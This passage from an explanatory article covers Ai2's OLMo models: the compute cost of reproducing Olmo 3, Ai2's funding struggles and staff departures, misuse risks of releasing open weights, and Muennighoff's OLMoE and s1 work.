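Few researchers can afford to use everything Ai2 publishes. Ettinger and colleagues report that producing Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes the research that led to the recipe and the extra training for Olmo 3.1. A university group could inspect the whole process but might not be able to afford to repeat it to check the results.

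But most questions don't require a full run. Starting from the published checkpoint, a group could repeat one run of mid-training on 512 chips in about a day and a half, for roughly $37,000 at the same price. A cheaper option is to pretrain the smallest Olmicro model, which Ai2 says takes about a day on one machine with eight newer chips. These experiments can test a particular choice but can't confirm that the full recipe produces the reported 32B model.

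Ai2 itself has struggled with the cost. When its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced his departure in March 2026, board chair Bill Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". At least ten former Ai2 staff then joined Microsoft, including Dirk Groeneveld, Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2 replied that its mission had not changed and pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project backed by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. Ai2 continued the work in later releases, though not at the scale of the largest open-weight models.

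### Misuse

Once Ai2 has released a model's weights, it can't take them back or control how people use them. About 5% of the prompts in the first stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training concern safety, but this offers limited protection because anyone can train the base model without them. Public training code and data make that easier.

Groeneveld and colleagues argued against a stricter licence because comparable models were already available. That argument still holds reasonably well for Olmo 3, since anyone looking for a capable model to misuse can download a stronger one. It would not hold for the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability. It also applies more to the model than to the recipe, which could help others build new models. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its openness index that safety can be a reason to withhold information, and does not treat the highest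 score as the best choice for every model.

### Muennighoff's statements and later models

In *Introducing OLMoE*, a post for Contextual AI, Muennighoff called OLMoE "a first-of-its-kind fully open-source" mixture-of-experts model and listed its public data, code, logs and checkpoints. He equally emphasized its performance for its cost, since developers can run OLMoE where larger open models are too slow. In the OLMoE paper, he and his co-authors also argued that the lack of public data and recipes was holding back research on models of this type. These statements concern one project and are not a general position on what every developer should publish.

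Muennighoff's best-known later model, s1 (2025), was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than on OLMo. The *s1* paper is about improving a model's answers by making it reason for longer. Muennighoff and his co-authors trained the model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They released their data, code and weights, but Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data, so s1 is not fully open in the sense that OLMoE is.

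No comparable OLMo model was available when s1 came out in January 2025. The largest OLMo 2 model then had 13 billion parameters, and Ai2 did not release the 32B version until March. Ai2 had also pretrained OLMo 2 on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, which is short for a model that has to write long chains of reasoning.
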